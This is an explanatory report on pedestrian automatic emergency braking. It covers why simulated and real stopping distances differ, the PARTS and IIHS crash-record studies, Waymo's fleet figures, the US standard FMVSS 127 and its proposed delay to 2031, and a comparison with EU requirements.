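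In the road test by Nguyen and colleagues, the car stopped about a meter closer to the pedestrian than in simulation, which shows the effect of sensor noise. Before using a real person, they gave the car an artificial pedestrian signal, and it stopped reliably at the right distance. The error appeared when the distance came from the camera. They had already found that the camera's estimates fluctuated when the car was standing still, especially for people farther away.

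Their controller was sensitive to such errors. It calculated a target speed from the distance, then set the braking force according to the difference between that speed and the car's actual speed. With their published settings, a sudden half-meter error in the distance changes the requested force by at least 4,000 newtons, which changes the deceleration of a 1,725-kilogram car by at least 2.3 m/s². This would explain why the real brakes kept engaging and releasing while the simulated ones worked smoothly.

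Nguyen and colleagues suggest that their brake model may also have been too simple, since the same command slowed the real and simulated cars differently. Both results come from one car at about 18 mph, so an engineer couldn't use them to derive a correction for another system.

The length of a simulator's time steps can affect whether the simulated car crashes. Prebet and colleagues found that it caused some crashes in which the car braked fully, which their proof had ruled out. A simple simulator moves the car at its old speed for a whole step before slowing it down. This adds about 0.7 meters to the stopping distance from 50 km/h at ten steps a second, but only 7 centimeters at 100 steps a second.

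The researchers also found that the simulator's "brake" command could make a car speed up. In the default settings, the command only lowered the car's target speed by one notch. If the car was traveling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "braking" lowered the target to 15 m/s, so the car still accelerated. The researchers had to change the settings and train a new network before they could apply their analysis.

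Engineers can reduce the gap between the simulation and the real car by measuring each part on the car. They can record the detector's errors at different distances and in different light, then add errors of the same size and duration to the simulation. They can also measure how long the brakes take to build pressure and add the same delay. To check the result, they run a set of scenarios both on a track and in the simulator, and compare when the car detects the pedestrian dummy, when it starts to brake, how hard it brakes and where it stops. The set should include some scenarios that they did not use to adjust the simulator.

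The remaining difference between simulated and track tests determines how much margin a simulated pass needs. If the real car stops up to 1 meter closer to the dummy than the simulated one, a simulated stop with half a meter to spare should count as a failure until a track test shows otherwise.

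## Checking the claims against road crashes and regulation

Simulations and track tests measure how a car brakes in situations that a tester chooses. Researchers compare the crash records of cars with and without pedestrian AEB to find out whether it reduces the number of people hit on real roads.

### The PARTS studies

The largest comparison comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which automakers share data with NHTSA. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, the US Department of Transportation funds the work, and the nonprofit MITRE links and analyzes the data. Nine automakers listed the equipment on 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, and MITRE matched the lists to police reports of 21.2 million crashes.

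The first results came out in January 2025. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* reports that cars with pedestrian AEB had 9 percent fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside a vehicle, including pedestrians, cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs. AEB cut rear-end crashes by about half.

The researchers didn't know how far each car had been driven, so they used a method called quasi-induced exposure. They counted how often cars with and without pedestrian AEB were hit from behind, which should depend on how much the cars are driven and not on whether they can brake for a pedestrian. Suppose cars without pedestrian AEB hit 100 people for every 1,000 times they are struck from behind, and cars with it hit 90. The estimated reduction is then 10 percent.

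This method would overstate the benefit if AEB itself made cars more likely to be hit from behind, for example through false braking. If AEB raised the number of those crashes by 3 percent, a measured reduction of 8.5 percent would mean a true reduction of 5.8 percent. The researchers support their method by citing a comparison based on actual mileage.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) broke down the results by the worst injury in each crash.

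| Worst injury | Reduction with pedestrian AEB | 95% confidence interval | Crashes, cars with it | Crashes, cars without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% | 4,173 | 13,047 |
| Moderate or worse | 7.9% | 2.1 to 13.3% | 3,077 | 9,557 |
| Serious or fatal | 10.0% | 1.5 to 17.8% | 1,268 | 4,223 |

None of the intervals includes zero, which is good evidence that pedestrian AEB has some benefit. The differences between the rows are well within the statistical error, so they don't show that AEB works better against serious injuries. There were too few deaths to analyze separately.

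The analysis left out crashes without injuries because police reports miss many of them. A crash therefore counts as prevented if the system slowed the car enough that the pedestrian was unhurt. The estimates were higher for model years 2020 to 2023 than for earlier ones, but not significantly. The researchers also found no measurable effect of light conditions. Darkness may have made little difference, or they may have had too little data to detect its effect.

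The same study estimated a 49.1 percent reduction in rear-end crashes, with a narrow interval of 48.5 to 49.7 percent. Part of the gap is probably because pedestrian crashes are harder to prevent. A car ahead is large and usually in view and in the same lane for some time before a crash, whereas a pedestrian may enter the lane a second before impact.

### The earlier IIHS estimate

A study published three years earlier found a much larger benefit. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), cars with pedestrian AEB had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes in all light conditions combined, and 30 percent fewer that caused an injury. Cicchino's *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022) compared cars with and without the system among models that offered it as an optional extra, using both crashes per insured vehicle year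 and quasi-induced exposure. The study covered more than 1,500 crashes (Streetsblog USA, 2022).

For nearly 650 of the crashes, Cicchino had details of the lighting, the speed limit and what the car was doing. Automotive Fleet reports the results.

| Condition | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Artificial light at dawn, at dusk or at night | 33% |
| Night, no street lighting | none found |
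| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | none found |
| Car turning | none found |

Only some of the 650 crashes happened on unlit roads, so the study could have missed a small benefit there. But the result fits the track tests described earlier, in which several cars failed to brake for a dummy at night. The result matters because 34 percent of US pedestrian deaths between 2015 and 2019 occurred on unlit roads at night, according to NHTSA figures that Streetsblog USA cites.

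### Why one study found 27 percent and the other 9

Chance error in the PARTS estimate can't explain the gap, because the estimate's interval ends at about 13 percent. Several differences between the studies could contribute to the gap.

The IIHS result may partly reflect who bought the cars, since a person who pays extra for a safety system may also be a more careful driver. If the buyers in the study would have hit 20 percent fewer people even without the system, then the system accounts for a reduction of only 9 percent. Quasi-induced exposure corrects for how much people drive, but not for how carefully they watch for pedestrians.

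The studies also counted different crashes. PARTS included cyclists and people on scooters, whom a system designed for pedestrians may not recognize. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two results. Even if pedestrian AEB prevented 27 percent of crashes with pedestrians and none with anyone else, the average would fall to 9 percent only if pedestrians were just a third of the people hit.

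The mix of conditions matters in the same way. Suppose a system prevents a third of crashes in good conditions and none in the dark, on fast roads or in turns. It would prevent 27 percent of all crashes if about four-fifths happened in good conditions, and 9 percent if just over a quarter did. The mix of conditions probably doesn't differ that much between two sets of US crashes.

Vehicle age could push the estimates either way. PARTS covers newer cars, whose systems should be better. But few recent cars lack pedestrian AEB, and newer cars have fewer crashes of every kind, so the researchers subtracted an estimated model-year effect for cars from 2020 onward. If they subtracted too much, their estimate is too low.

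Driver behavior could also reduce the measured benefit. Some drivers switch the system off, and others may pay less attention because they rely on it. The PARTS data showed only what equipment each car had when it left the factory, not whether the driver kept it on.

The lower figure is probably the better estimate for the US fleet. It is based on about 17,000 injury crashes, and it doesn't depend on comparing people who chose a safety option with people who declined it. The IIHS study is more informative about where the systems work, because PARTS could not detect any differences between conditions.

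### What these figures leave out

The 9 percent reduction is an average over nine years of designs from nine automakers. Some designs used only a camera and others added radar, but the PARTS data do not distinguish between them or show which cars used a neural network as a detector or had a runtime guard. The average could include both very good systems and nearly useless ones. PARTS publishes only combined results, to protect the automakers' data, so a buyer can't look up a particular model.

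Police reports seldom contain the car's speed before the crash or what the driver could see. They can't show whether the detector missed the pedestrian, whether it found them too late, or whether the car was going too fast to stop. Neither study measured false braking.

A developer could measure the effect of a guard by adding it to some cars of the same model through a software update and comparing them with the rest. For an 80 percent chance of confirming a 10 percent reduction in pedestrian crashes, the comparison would need roughly 1,500 crashes among cars without the guard and nearly as many among cars with it, even if the researchers knew exactly how far each group had driven. Most developers will get an answer much sooner from recorded near misses and the simulated tests described earlier.

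### Driverless fleets

The pedestrian figures for driverless cars come mainly from the companies that run them. In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January of that year. They reported 92 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. They estimated the human rate from police reports and traffic volumes, then adjusted it for unreported crashes and for the streets where Waymo drives.

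This 92 percent isn't comparable with the 9 percent from PARTS. PARTS compared human drivers with and without a braking aid, while Waymo compared its whole driving system with human drivers, including those who were drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. A driverless car that approaches a crosswalk slowly may never need emergency braking, so the 92 percent doesn't measure how well that braking works.

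The result is still strong evidence that Waymo's cars injured far fewer pedestrians than typical drivers. The main uncertainties are the estimated human rate, which Waymo calculated itself, and the small number of pedestrian crashes involving its cars. The period also ended a year before the Santa Monica collision, and the result doesn't apply to other companies' cars.

### What the US standard requires

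Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, covers new cars and light trucks weighing up to 4,536 kg (10,000 pounds) when fully loaded. Its legal text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) to work for pedestrians at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph), and for vehicles ahead at up to 145 km/h (90 mph).

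In the track tests, the car must warn the driver and then brake without touching the pedestrian mannequin. The tests use adult and child mannequins, and in one scenario two parked vehicles hide the mannequin. For the night tests, the light on the track may not exceed 0.2 lux, a hundredth of what federal guidance recommends at crosswalks, so a car that detects people only under streetlights would fail. The car has to pass on low beams and again on high beams.

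The other conditions are favorable, with a dry road, clean sensors, and no rain or fog. Testers are not allowed to drive toward a low sun.

The standard also includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, which can produce a strong radar echo. In the other, it passes between two parked vehicles. The system may not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the driver's braking in either test. These tests cover two known causes of false braking, but they give little indication of how often a car will brake needlessly in traffic. Neither test includes a person who walks toward the curb and stops.

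The system must also monitor itself for malfunctions, including blocked sensors, and turn on a warning light if it can no longer meet the standard. In ADAC's older test, a VW gave no warning when its lidar was covered. A car that did this would violate the standard if it could no longer brake as required. Manufacturers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except in police vehicles.

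A manufacturer can use any design that passes FMVSS 127. The standard does not specify sensors, neural networks or guards, and it does not require an independent check on the detector.

### The dispute over a single test run

Automakers object most strongly to the no-contact rule. They asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass if it succeeds in, for example, five out of seven runs. Their trade group pointed out that brake timing varied by at least 0.15 seconds in tests with three vehicles. NHTSA (2024) rejected both requests, replying that the law allows it to set standards that force technology to improve and that one car priced below the market average had already met the requirements.

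The number of runs per test greatly affects which cars pass. Suppose a car avoids the mannequin in 98 percent of runs and faces 20 different tests. With one run each, slight variations between runs leave it only a 67 percent chance of passing them all, so its manufacturer has to build in a considerable margin. Under the automakers' alternative, which requires five successes in seven runs, it would almost certainly pass. But a car that hit the mannequin in 15 percent of runs would also have a 93 percent chance of passing each test.

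The trade group also argued that stopping fully could cause rear-end collisions. NHTSA answered that a following driver who keeps a safe distance would not hit the car. That is true, but many drivers follow too closely, as the calculations on the hard-brake override assumed.

### The proposed delay

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 1, 2029 to September 1, 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speed and in low light, and that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected." The agency also wants to add a procedure for checking the malfunction warning and is asking for data on false braking.

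This is a proposed rule, open for comment for 60 days after publication, and the 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA issues a final rule. NHTSA's headline is misleading because it uses the word "extends." FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports the change as already made.

In the notice, quoted by Land Line, NHTSA also fears that manufacturers, which certify their own cars, may be unable to certify some models under the current deadline and so could not sell them. The automakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued over the standard in January 2025. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court put the case on hold the next month while the government reviewed the rule. The group now wants changes to the requirements as well as more time. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux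 constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that, according to the group's president, cars with AEB will brake unpredictably without the changes.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), because the industry already had more than five years to comply and 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. The group also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's effort to deploy driverless cars faster, since those cars depend on automatic braking. The National Consumers League (2026) has also criticized the proposal.

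The 90 percent figure doesn't show whether automakers can comply, since equipping a car with AEB is much easier than passing these tests. AAA's night tests give some support to both sides. One ordinary car avoided the dummy every time, so good performance in the dark is possible at 40 km/h. But another car usually hit it, many manufacturers still need to improve considerably, and the standard also covers higher speeds.

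NHTSA has changed its view of how quickly emergency braking is improving. In 2024, it cited IIHS results in which the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10 to 56 percent in one model year. Those tests used a vehicle as the target, so progress on pedestrians at night could still be slow. The November announcement gives no failure rates, so it is hard to judge whether two more years are necessary.

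The agency previously estimated that the rule, once fully in effect, would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, counting both vehicle and pedestrian crashes. If the whole benefit arrived two years late, there would eventually be at least 720 more deaths and 48,000 more injuries, spread over many years as new cars replace old ones. The harm from the delay would be smaller if manufacturers improved their systems voluntarily, or if an early deadline led to more false braking.

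Consumers will also have to wait longer for official ratings, because NHTSA (2025) postponed the pedestrian AEB tests in its car-rating program from model year 2026 to 2027.

### The European requirement

Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the European Union's general vehicle-safety law, has required AEB that detects pedestrians and cyclists on new types of car since July 2024 and on all new cars since July 2026. United Nations Regulation No. 152 sets out the tests. In its pedestrian test, a dummy crosses at 5 km/h in daylight while the car approaches at 20 to 60 km/h.

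| | United States (FMVSS 127) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for all new cars | September 2029 (proposed: 2031) | July 2026 |
| Light in pedestrian tests | daylight and darkness | daylight |
| Contact with the pedestrian dummy | not allowed | allowed at the higher test speeds if the car has slowed enough |
| Cyclists | not tested | tested |
| Off switch for the driver | banned, with narrow exceptions | allowed, but AEB comes back on at the next start |
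| Who certifies the car | the manufacturer | a government approval authority |

The European rule took effect sooner because it requires less. A car can pass the European pedestrian test and still fail to detect anyone on an unlit road. The US tests would reveal that failure, but under the proposal they would not apply to all new cars until five years after the European deadline. Neither set of tests includes rain or fog, so a developer whose operational design domain includes them has to test those conditions separately.
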